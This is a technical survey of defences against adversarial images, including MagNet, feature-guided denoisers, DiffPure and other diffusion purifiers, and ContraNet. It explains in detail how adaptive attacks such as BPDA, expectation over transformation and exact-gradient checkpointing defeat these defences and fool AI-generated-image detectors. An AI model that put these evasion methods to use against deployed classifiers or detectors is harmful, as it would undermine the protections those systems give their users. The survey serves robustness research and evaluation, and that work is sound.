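Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet fails against an attacker who has its weights. Such an attacker can treat the autoencoder and classifier as one large network and attack that. When Meng and Chen tried this against the reformer, every attack succeeded. They aimed instead to defend against an attacker who knows how MagNet was built and trained but doesn't have the trained weights. They called this setting "graybox", though some other papers use "grey-box" for a weaker, oblivious attacker.

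Their inspiration was the secret key in cryptography. A defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each picture. To make them differ, Meng and Chen trained eight together on the loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}(x, A_i(x)) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}(A_i(x), \bar{A}(x))$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\bar{A}(x)$ is the average of the eight reconstructions. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards autoencoders that disagree with the average. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

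They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 against one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet picked the attacked autoencoder and above 90% when it picked any other. Because MagNet chose at random among eight autoencoders, accuracy averaged about 81%. They left out the detectors, because the standard attack couldn't handle them, and kept $\kappa$ at 0. More importantly, they never tried attacking several autoencoders at once.

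### Building a copy of the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried that attack a few months later. They played an attacker who had never seen the defender's autoencoders, and trained 32 of their own. Then they looked for a picture $x'$ that would fool all of these at once:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \, \ell_c(x') + d \, \ell_d(x')$$

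The term $\ell_c$ adds a penalty for each autoencoder whose output the classifier doesn't yet assign the attacker's chosen label, and $\ell_d$ adds a penalty for each detector whose score is above its threshold. The constants $c$ and $d$ weight these penalties against the size of the change. To leave a margin, Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds of their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, which made them stricter than MagNet's, which flagged 0.1%.

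A picture that fools 32 autoencoders usually fools a 33rd. The attack got the chosen label past the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ distortion rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, 0.45 is about 2/255 per value, so MagNet forced the attacker to make larger changes, but still ones that nobody would see. (Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from its description, because the published code covered only MNIST.)

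The attack succeeded under conditions that Meng and Chen had claimed MagNet could withstand, in which the attacker knew the design but not the weights. The randomness didn't help because the autoencoders shared too many weaknesses.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence that uses a different kind of generative network as its denoiser. Their adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the clean originals before denoising and 5.8 after, and the denoiser darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn. A trained denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can aim a perturbation at it as well as at the classifier.

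Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found the same weakness in a detector that used a generative model to estimate how probable each image was. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 99.7% of PGD images from an oblivious attacker on CIFAR-10. When they added the probability estimate to the attacker's loss, the detector flagged none, and the model gave the adversarial images higher probabilities than the clean ones.

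Some detectors of AI-generated images now use reconstruction error too, and they are no safer from attack. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) added imperceptible perturbations to fake images, which raised their reconstruction error so that detectors classified them as real. The same images also fooled other reconstruction-based detectors. MagNet itself is now used mainly as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, includes it in a comparison, set to a false positive rate of 15%.

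### Small errors that grow

Liao and colleagues worked with ImageNet photographs, which are much harder to reconstruct than digits. To protect Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, they trained a denoiser on pairs of clean photographs and their adversarial versions. They made 210,000 adversarial images from 30,000 photographs, using one-step and multi-step gradient attacks on three classifiers, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

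An ordinary autoencoder lost too much fine detail and cut accuracy on clean photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%. It was replaced with a U-net, which has shortcuts that carry detail from the early layers straight to the late ones. This U-net predicts the perturbation and subtracts it instead of reconstructing the whole image, and it kept clean accuracy at 75.3%.

At first they trained it in the usual way, to bring the pixels of the denoised picture $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to those of the clean picture $x$:

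$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \| x - \hat{x} \|_1$$

On attacks aimed at Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255, the denoiser cut pixel error by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy on those images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The ordinary autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the denoiser, yet it raised accuracy to 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the network. At each layer $l$ they computed

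$$E_l = \frac{\| f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \|}{\| f_l(x) \|}$$

where $f_l$ is the output of that layer, $x$ the clean picture and $x_p$ an altered one. On 30 adversarial pictures, the denoised versions started out with little error in the pixels, but the error grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was almost as large as if nobody had denoised the picture, and much larger than the error that random noise produced. They named this the error amplification effect.

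Amplification can't be the whole explanation. If the network multiplied every part of the perturbation by the same factor, a 60% cut in the pixels would still be a 60% cut at the top layer. The denoiser probably removed mostly the parts that the classifier ignores. The pixel loss doesn't favor removing the parts that affect the classifier, because it counts each unit of brightness error equally anywhere in the image.

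The growth may also be uneven across layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured it across 12 combinations of dataset and model and found that a few transitions between layers often account for most of it. The choice of layer could therefore matter a good deal for a detector that compares embeddings.

### Training on features

The remedy was to keep the U-net and change the loss. In place of the pixels, Liao and colleagues compared what the classifier makes of the two pictures:

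$$L_{\text{feature}} = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1$$

Training adjusts only the denoiser and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. In one version, $f_l$ is the output of the last convolutional layer, which is close to what this report calls the embedding. In another, it is the logits. Neither version needs the correct labels, but a third uses them to train the denoiser directly on the classifier's loss.

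The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 photographs. "Same models" means the attacks targeted Inception v3, alone or together with the two other classifiers used in training. "New model" means they targeted Inception v4, which was not used in training. None of the attacks took the denoiser into account. For comparison, the third row shows the accuracy of a version of Inception v3 hardened by the method of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a classifier on adversarial images made with several other models.

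| Defence | Clean | Same models, 4/255 | Same models, 16/255 | New model, 4/255 | New model, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser, last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser, logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
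| Denoiser, correct labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss, with the same architecture and training pictures, raised accuracy in the hardest column from 13.8% to 69.2%. Accuracy in the "same models" columns is inflated because the training set contained the same kinds of attack on the same classifiers. But the gains on the new model are also large. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for that ResNet (71.7% against 72.9%, at 16/255).

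Surprisingly, the pictures denoised by the logit version were further from the clean originals, measured in pixels, than the adversarial pictures were. The denoiser removed some of the perturbation, but it also added changes of its own that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues called the denoiser an "anti-adversarial transformer".

This is a strong argument against detecting adversarial images by how much their pixels change, as MagNet's reconstruction detector does. Judged by pixel distance, the useless denoiser looked like a success and the useful one looked like a failure. Measuring distance in the upper layers gave the correct result for both, because those layers determine the label.

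Liao and colleagues measured the distance to the clean picture, but a deployed detector doesn't have that picture and can only compare the suspect picture with its denoised version. If the denoiser leaves the harmful part of the perturbation in place, both embeddings may be wrong in the same way, and the shift between them will be small. So a detector that compares embeddings still needs a denoiser that disturbs that harmful part.

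### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between attacks and defences that Google Brain ran for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Teams submitted 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label, 65 that aimed for a particular one, and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and gave the resulting images to every defence. The attacks had no access to the defences they would face.

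Liao and colleagues entered as part of a team from Tsinghua University. Their entry used four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged the classifiers' logits. It came first with a score of 95.3%. The runner-up scored 92.4% and took more than twice as long to run. The team also won both attack tracks.

That score is an average over all the attacks. Against the attack it handled worst, the winning defence classified only 11.8% of the images correctly. The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case result, 53.6%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that denoising can be effective in practice against attackers with no access to the defence, but fails when the attacker knows about it.

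### Attacking the guided denoiser

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the published denoiser with full access to it. The denoiser is a U-net, an ordinary neural network that gradients can pass through, so they could run PGD, an existing attack, on the denoiser and classifier together. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label succeeded 100% of the time. Uesato and colleagues had independently done much the same with a smaller budget of 2/255. Their copy of the defence kept 75% accuracy against an oblivious attacker but 0% against one who attacked the whole system.

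Uesato and colleagues also cited a precedent from 2014, when Gu and Rigazio found that adding an autoencoder made a digit classifier *more* vulnerable to an informed attacker.

Whether this refutes Liao and colleagues depends on what they claimed. They called the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box", which usually means the attacker knows everything, but those attackers knew only the classifier. They conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word under an earlier definition by Carlini and Wagner. They also argued that attackers rarely have full access to practical systems, so defences against attackers without it are more useful.

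Athalye and Carlini quoted the footnote and rejected the standard. They wrote that Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker, and that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. In their experience, defences that fail against fully informed attackers also tend to fail against less informed ones.

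The two sides hardly disagree on the facts. Uesato and colleagues, who broke the denoiser, still credited it with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model. Athalye and Carlini didn't test that case, so the best evidence on it is still the competition, where the denoiser did very well on average but badly against at least one attack. But anyone can download the denoiser's code and weights, so secrecy is poor protection. MagNet is the clearer failure, since Carlini and Wagner beat it under the conditions its designers had chosen.

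### When the filter has no useful gradient

MagNet and the guided denoiser let gradients through, unlike many other filters, such as the rounding in bit-depth reduction. He et al. had a workaround for that one filter.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave a more general solution, which they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A denoiser $g$ that preserves the picture has to satisfy $g(x) \approx x$. A function whose output always equals its input is the identity, and its derivative is 1. So the tester runs the real denoiser when computing the classifier's output, and pretends that it is the identity when computing the gradient:

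$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x) \Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the current version of the attacked picture. The tester denoises $\hat{x}$, finds what change to the *denoised* picture would move the output of the classifier $f$ in the desired direction, and makes that change to $\hat{x}$ itself.

A hypothetical pixel has a brightness of 0.475, and a three-bit filter rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/7, which is 0.429. If a brighter output would raise the wrong label's score, the true gradient is still zero, because nudging the pixel to 0.476 leaves the output at 0.429. BPDA leaves the rounding out of its gradient calculation, so its gradient points toward a brighter pixel. With steps of 0.01, the first two steps don't change the output, but the third brings the pixel to 0.505 and the output to 0.571. The pixel has changed by 0.03, within a limit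 of 8/255, while the classifier's input has changed by nearly five times as much.

The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps than an ordinary one. The tester keeps the real filter when computing the output, because Athalye and colleagues found that replacing it there too made the attack much weaker or useless. If the filter is not close to the identity, the tester can substitute another smooth function that resembles it for the gradient.

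They tested these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven of the nine relied on blocking the gradient, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six was a set of image filters that included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Treating these filters as the identity function when computing the gradient was accurate enough for the attack to work. For the filters that were random, they also averaged the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation. With the strongest filter in the set, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

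Another was PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model to change each image into a more probable one nearby. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and had dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. An attack using BPDA reduced that accuracy to 9%.

The approximation succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. It is also poorly suited to diffusion purifiers, because they add a lot of random noise before removing any.

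A tester can also attack a classifier without computing gradients. Uesato and colleagues made small random changes to a picture and used the resulting changes in the classifier's scores to estimate how to alter the picture further. The method was slow, but at a budget of 2/255 it reduced the accuracy of a classifier behind JPEG compression from 15% to 0%.

Some filter designers have since run BPDA on their own filters. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, tested a Wiener filter that protects models which label every pixel of a street scene. It held up better than five older filters, including JPEG compression and median smoothing, but their attack ran for 20 steps, while Athalye and colleagues had used between 100 and 10,000.

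## DiffPure: removing perturbations with a diffusion model

MagNet's autoencoders and the guided denoiser clean a picture in a single pass. A diffusion model works in many small steps, most of them partly random, so it is harder to attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to a suspect picture, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

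DiffPure removes perturbations but doesn't flag adversarial images. The detector CIDER also uses a diffusion model as its denoiser, and the purifiers DiffPure-VLM and DiffCAP apply the same idea to vision-language models, so DiffPure's record against attackers who know about the defense is relevant to all three.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to undo noise. Its developers first spoil clean pictures on purpose. In the forward process, they add a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) at each of many steps, often 1,000, and shrink the picture slightly each time to make room for it:

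$$x_t = \sqrt{1 - \beta_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after step $t$, $\beta_t$ sets how much noise that step adds, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. Independent Gaussian noise adds up to more Gaussian noise, so one formula gives the picture at any step directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1 - \beta$ up to step $t$. It starts near 1, when the picture is almost clean, and falls towards 0, when almost only noise is left.

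The developers then train a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to look at a noisy picture and predict the noise in it, by minimising

$$\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \|^2$$

averaged over many pictures and steps. They always have the right answer, because they added the noise themselves. To predict well, the network has to learn what real pictures look like, since it must decide which parts of $x_t$ belong to the picture.

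The reverse process uses these predictions to remove the noise a little at a time. The best-known version, DDPM, updates the picture like this:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \left( x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$. The part in brackets subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, and dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ undoes the shrinking. The last term puts back a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. Many different pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and these random nudges let the process settle on one of them instead of a blurry average. Starting from pure noise, the reverse process generates a new picture.

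### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

DiffPure starts partway through. Nie and colleagues use a continuous version of the process, in which time runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). They take the suspect picture $x_a$ and jump to a chosen time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

In this notation, $\alpha(t^*)$ corresponds to $\bar\alpha_t$. DiffPure then runs the reverse process back to time 0 and classifies the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on adversarial images.

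The argument for adding noise first is that it makes clean and attacked pictures harder to tell apart. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked ones. Nie and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, \beta(t)\, D_F(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

The Fisher divergence $D_F$ averages the squared difference between the slopes of the two log-probabilities, so it can't be negative. The gap between the distributions therefore shrinks as long as they differ.

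This guarantees that the distributions get closer, but not that they are close by time $t^*$. Suppose $\alpha(t^*)$ is 0.9 and brightness runs from −1 to 1, as is usual in these models. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 then changes each value by up to 0.06, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as much. But in a weighted sum of the values, a perturbation aligned with the weights adds up, while the noise mostly cancels out. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and weights of equal size $m$, the perturbation can change the sum by about $183m$, and the noise typically changes it by about $18m$. The noise alone therefore doesn't hide the perturbation, so the denoiser has to remove both.

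More noise also erases more of the picture. Nie and colleagues showed that, with high probability, the purified picture $\hat{x}$ differs from the clean picture $x$ by at most

$$\|\delta\| + C_1 \sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)} - 1} + \frac{C_2}{2} \ln \frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. More noise means a smaller $\alpha(t^*)$, which makes the last two terms larger. The bound is lowest at $t^* = 0$, where DiffPure does nothing at all. It therefore describes the cost of noise but gives no evidence of a benefit, and it is loose: in the example above, the middle term alone is more than seven times the size of the perturbation.

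The best value of $t^*$ has to be found by experiment. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised robust accuracy against a BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. With still more noise, robust accuracy eventually falls too, because the reverse process can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this "purification error" in *NADD*. How much noise can be added depends on the classification task. When the task was to detect glasses in large portraits, clean accuracy was still 93.8% with $t^*$ raised to 0.5.

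### Why the first tests used approximate gradients

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable classifier adversarially trained without extra data. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and the attacker knew about DiffPure but had only approximate gradients.

Software normally computes a gradient by storing the intermediate results of a calculation and working backwards through them. Longer calculations need more memory, and DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per picture. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous equation and solves a second equation for the gradient. This needs only a constant amount of memory, but it is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving both equations stay small.

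*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed another shortcut called the surrogate process. The tester computes gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps, uses them to make an adversarial image, and tries that image on the full purifier. These gradients aren't exact either, but they worked far better. The paper also found that AutoAttack succeeds less often against diffusion purifiers than PGD with gradients averaged over the purifier's randomness. Nguyen and colleagues list DiffPure's accuracy as 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD.

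Gradient checkpointing removes the need for either shortcut. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, describe how it works. During purification, the tester saves only the picture at each step and the random noise that went into that step, and discards everything the network computed in between. To get the gradient, the tester starts from the last step, reruns it from the saved picture and noise, and applies the chain rule:

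$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

The tester then discards that step's calculation and moves on to the step before it, so memory only has to hold the network's intermediate values for one step at a time. The tester must save the noise because rerunning a step with new noise would give the gradient of a different purification.

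Checkpointing is slower because every step runs twice. Du and colleagues tested another kind of iterative purifier and found that the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing handled all 1,500.

### Averaging over random draws

Even an exact gradient can mislead, because DiffPure gives a different result each time it runs. A gradient from one run shows how to fool the classifier for that particular noise, and the next run will use different noise. An informed attacker therefore aims at the average output over all possible noise, which in practice means averaging over $H$ runs:

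$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(T(x)) \right] \approx \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h)$$

Here $T$ is the random purifier, $f$ the classifier and $\hat{x}_h$ the result of run $h$. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Athalye and colleagues used it against random filters. Averaging over 20 runs shrinks the random part of the gradient to about 22% of its size in a single run and keeps the part that all the runs share.

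It also takes a great deal of compute. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps, with 20 runs per step and 100 denoising steps per run, which comes to 200,000 denoising steps per picture, not counting the backward pass.

Randomness also complicates the scoring. Suppose a purified picture is misclassified by chance in 5% of runs. An attacker who checks it once at each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake will "succeed" more than 99% of the time, even if the attack has no effect. Du and colleagues avoided this by saving the attacked picture and purifying it again with fresh noise. They applied the same check to *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers that had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. With 50 fresh runs per picture, the accuracy was 61.57%. Testers had therefore overestimated some attacks and underestimated others.

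### The measured robustness of DiffPure

Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 42.75% using exact gradients and 50 purification runs per picture. *ADBM* (2024) had already used exact gradients, combining checkpointing with 200 attack steps and 20 runs per step. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar robust accuracy for DiffPure with a larger classifier.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

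| Year | Gradients used by the attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Approximate (adjoint method) | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| 2023 | Approximate (surrogate process) | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| 2024 | Exact (*ADBM*) | 90.5% | 45.8% |
| 2026 | Exact, larger classifier (*AMRM-Pure*) | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| 2026 | Exact, one run per picture in the final test (MEFA) | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| 2026 | Exact, 50 runs per picture in the final test (MEFA) | 93.3% | 42.8% |

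Most of the fall in accuracy came from the surrogate process in 2023, and exact gradients added little after that. The adjoint attack, which also used approximate gradients, was much weaker. When Du and colleagues reran it with PGD on a small set of pictures, accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 91.7%. The surrogate process lowered accuracy to 50.6% on their full set.

The two MEFA rows describe slightly different defences. Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to purify each picture once, so 45.7% is the fairer comparison with their 70.6%. Averaging over 50 runs makes the majority outcome almost certain, so the classifier almost always gets a picture right if it was right in 70% of single runs, and almost always gets it wrong if it was right in only 30%. Most clean pictures are in the first group, so averaging raises accuracy on clean pictures.

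The test sets are small because the attacks are so slow. Du and colleagues used 510 pictures, and one experiment on DiffPure took nine days on a workstation with three modest graphics cards. With so few pictures, the random choice of which to include can shift the result by about 4 percentage points either way. That could explain the differences among the last five rows of the table, but it is far too small to explain the 70.6%.

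Smaller samples are much less reliable. In another experiment, Du and colleagues ran the attack three times on the same 60 pictures, with 50 runs per picture. Robust accuracy averaged 56.7%, and the three results were within 3.3 points of each other. But the same kind of attack on all 510 pictures gave a robust accuracy of 41.8%. Repeating an attack on the same few pictures shows how much the purifier's randomness affects the result, but it can't show that those pictures were unusually easy.

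The ImageNet test used only 100 images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

A robust accuracy in the 40s is still far better than the 0% that the guided denoiser managed against a fully informed attacker. DiffPure also protects existing classifiers without retraining them. Adversarial training does better against the attack it prepares for: Nguyen and colleagues list three such classifiers at 65% to 66% under PGD on CIFAR-10. It does much worse against other attacks. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on per-pixel perturbations got only 4.8% of pictures right when the attacker warped them slightly instead, while DiffPure got 55.0%. (That figure also relied on approximate gradients, so it is probably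 too high.)

Much of DiffPure's remaining robustness may come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise added during the reverse process, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, even under their weak attack. *ADBM* reports a smaller drop with exact gradients, from 45.8% to 41.2%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers when the random noise is fixed and known to the attacker, and concludes that the purifiers can't remove adversarial perturbations. On this view, DiffPure resists attacks because the attacker can't find a direction that works for every draw of the noise. This fits the weighted-sum example above, where the noise was too weak to hide an aligned perturbation.

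A purifier's robust accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the perturbation it removes, because the purifier's randomness, which is a legitimate defence, can also raise that accuracy.

### Newer purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tried to escape the trade-off in choosing $t^*$. Their purifier, NADD, adds much more noise than DiffPure and then steers the reverse process back towards the original input:

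$$\hat{x}_{t_i} = \hat{x}_{t_{i+1}} + (t_i - t_{i+1}) \left[ (1 - w_i)\, \Phi_i + w_i\, c_i \right]$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the change the diffusion model proposes, $c_i$ points towards a target near the input, and the weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise decreases. The target is the input plus a random offset with a minimum and a maximum length. This should keep the result close enough to the input to preserve the content without copying the attacked picture.

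Steering also has to stop before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues steered throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the perturbation.

With the steering stopped early, NADD reached 59.52% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with full gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 runs per step. That is well above DiffPure but below adversarial training. NADD is also faster. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure. But the test covered only 512 images, and Nguyen and colleagues call for attacks tailored to NADD's weak points.

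Dou and colleagues use a model that hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial perturbations make it draw on irrelevant patches, which raises the reconstruction error. Their purifier, AMRM-Pure, therefore makes small changes to the picture that lower this error:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\left( x^{s-1} - \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x^{s-1}) \right) \right)$$

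where $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ the step size. This is projected gradient descent again, with the defender using it to repair a picture.

The version with a diffusion model reached 50.57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and fine-tuning it on the classifier's loss raised that to 62.13%. Dou and colleagues tested it on 512 pictures with exact gradients. These clearly improved attacks on DiffPure, but they may not be enough for this purifier because its sign function, like the rounding in bit-depth reduction, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An exact gradient therefore ignores how the purifier's corrections depend on the picture. An attack that replaced the sign function with a smoother one might do considerably better.

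All these results also depend on the limit on how much an attack can change each pixel. *TARO* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes across the picture. DiffBreak limits the visible difference, as measured by a model of human perception, but doesn't cap the change to individual pixels. Under this attack, standard diffusion purification had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This weakness makes sense because a denoiser learns to remove fine, random-looking noise, and a smooth change looks more like part of the picture. The purifier that *TARO* proposes kept substantially more accuracy under the same attack.

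### What purification does to a perturbation

Purification can affect a picture in very different ways even when robust accuracy is high. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined these effects directly in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They added random noise of 16/255 to a picture in five different patterns, purified each version, and recorded how every pixel of the output differed from the purified original. They averaged ten runs each time to keep the purifier's own randomness out of the comparison.

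If a pixel barely changed under any noise pattern, the purifier had removed the noise. If it always changed in the same direction, whether the noise had brightened or darkened it, the purifier had replaced the noise with its own consistent change. The remaining pixels still depended on the noise, so an attacker could use them.

The maps contain many consistent pixels and fewer where the noise had disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely restores the original response, and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation. They also found that diffusion purifiers change clean pictures in larger, more structured ways than blurring or JPEG compression does, which helps explain why BPDA's shortcut works badly on them. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy under a BPDA attack and 41.8% under an attack that used exact gradients.

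A shift detector can still work despite redirection, because it doesn't need to recover the clean picture. The changes to clean pictures are a bigger problem, because they force the detector to use a higher threshold, as median smoothing did with feature squeezing. It's unclear how much higher, because Wang and colleagues measured pixels, not embeddings.

The best noise level may also differ, because a detector may be able to use more noise than DiffPure does. A purifier has to produce a picture that the model can still interpret, but a detector can discard the denoised picture, so lost content matters only if it causes false alarms. Malik and colleagues' results with CLIP are consistent with this: strong noise separated attacked embeddings from clean ones better than weak noise did. The embedding shift will vary from run to run, so a detector would need to average several runs or accept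 that a borderline picture may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

In their main experiment, which is more worrying for detectors, Wang and colleagues attacked eight purifiers without access to any of them. They optimised images against a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, combined with the same classifier that the defences protected. They tested the attack on 500 photographs that every system had classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of them, depending on the purifier. Against DiffPure the success rate was 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary PGD attack on the classifier alone.

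The same pictures fooled the classifier 87.6% of the time when no purifier was used, so for at least 51% of them, the classifier was wrong both before and after DiffPure cleaned the picture. If it gave the same wrong label both times, a detector that compares labels would miss the attack. The embedding may still have changed, but Wang and colleagues did not study detection or measure that change.

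## MirrorCheck: comparing an image with one drawn from its caption

A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the picture, but in Wang and colleagues' tests DiffPure often left enough of the perturbation for the classifier to make a mistake again. Some detectors instead generate a new picture from the model's answer and check whether that picture resembles the original. If an attack has made the model call a dog a bus, the new picture will show a bus.

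### ContraNet: redrawing a picture from its label

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, built a detector of this kind for image classifiers and called it ContraNet. An encoder $E$ extracts the picture's low-level features, such as colours and textures. A generator $G$ combines them with the label that the classifier $C$ chose, and draws

$$x' = G(E(x), C(x))$$

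Another network then judges how similar $x'$ is to the input $x$, and ContraNet rejects the input if they are too different.

The generator learns from clean pictures with their correct labels, so it can reproduce a correctly labelled picture fairly well but draws something else if the label is wrong. For example, an attacker perturbs a road sign for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes until the classifier classifies it as an 80 km/h speed limit. The sign looks unchanged to a person, but the generator draws a speed-limit sign from that label.

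*MixDefense* (2021), an earlier paper that presents ContraNet, explains why ContraNet uses a trained network to compare images. Simple measures such as cosine similarity work badly on raw pictures because two photographs of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel.

Yang and colleagues tested attackers who had the encoder, the generator and the similarity network, and lacked only the discriminators, the networks used to train the generator. They argued that noise-like perturbations can't get past ContraNet even then. To remove the contradiction between the image and the wrong label, the attacker has to make the image look like what the label describes, such as a speed-limit sign. The label is then correct, so the image is no longer an attack.

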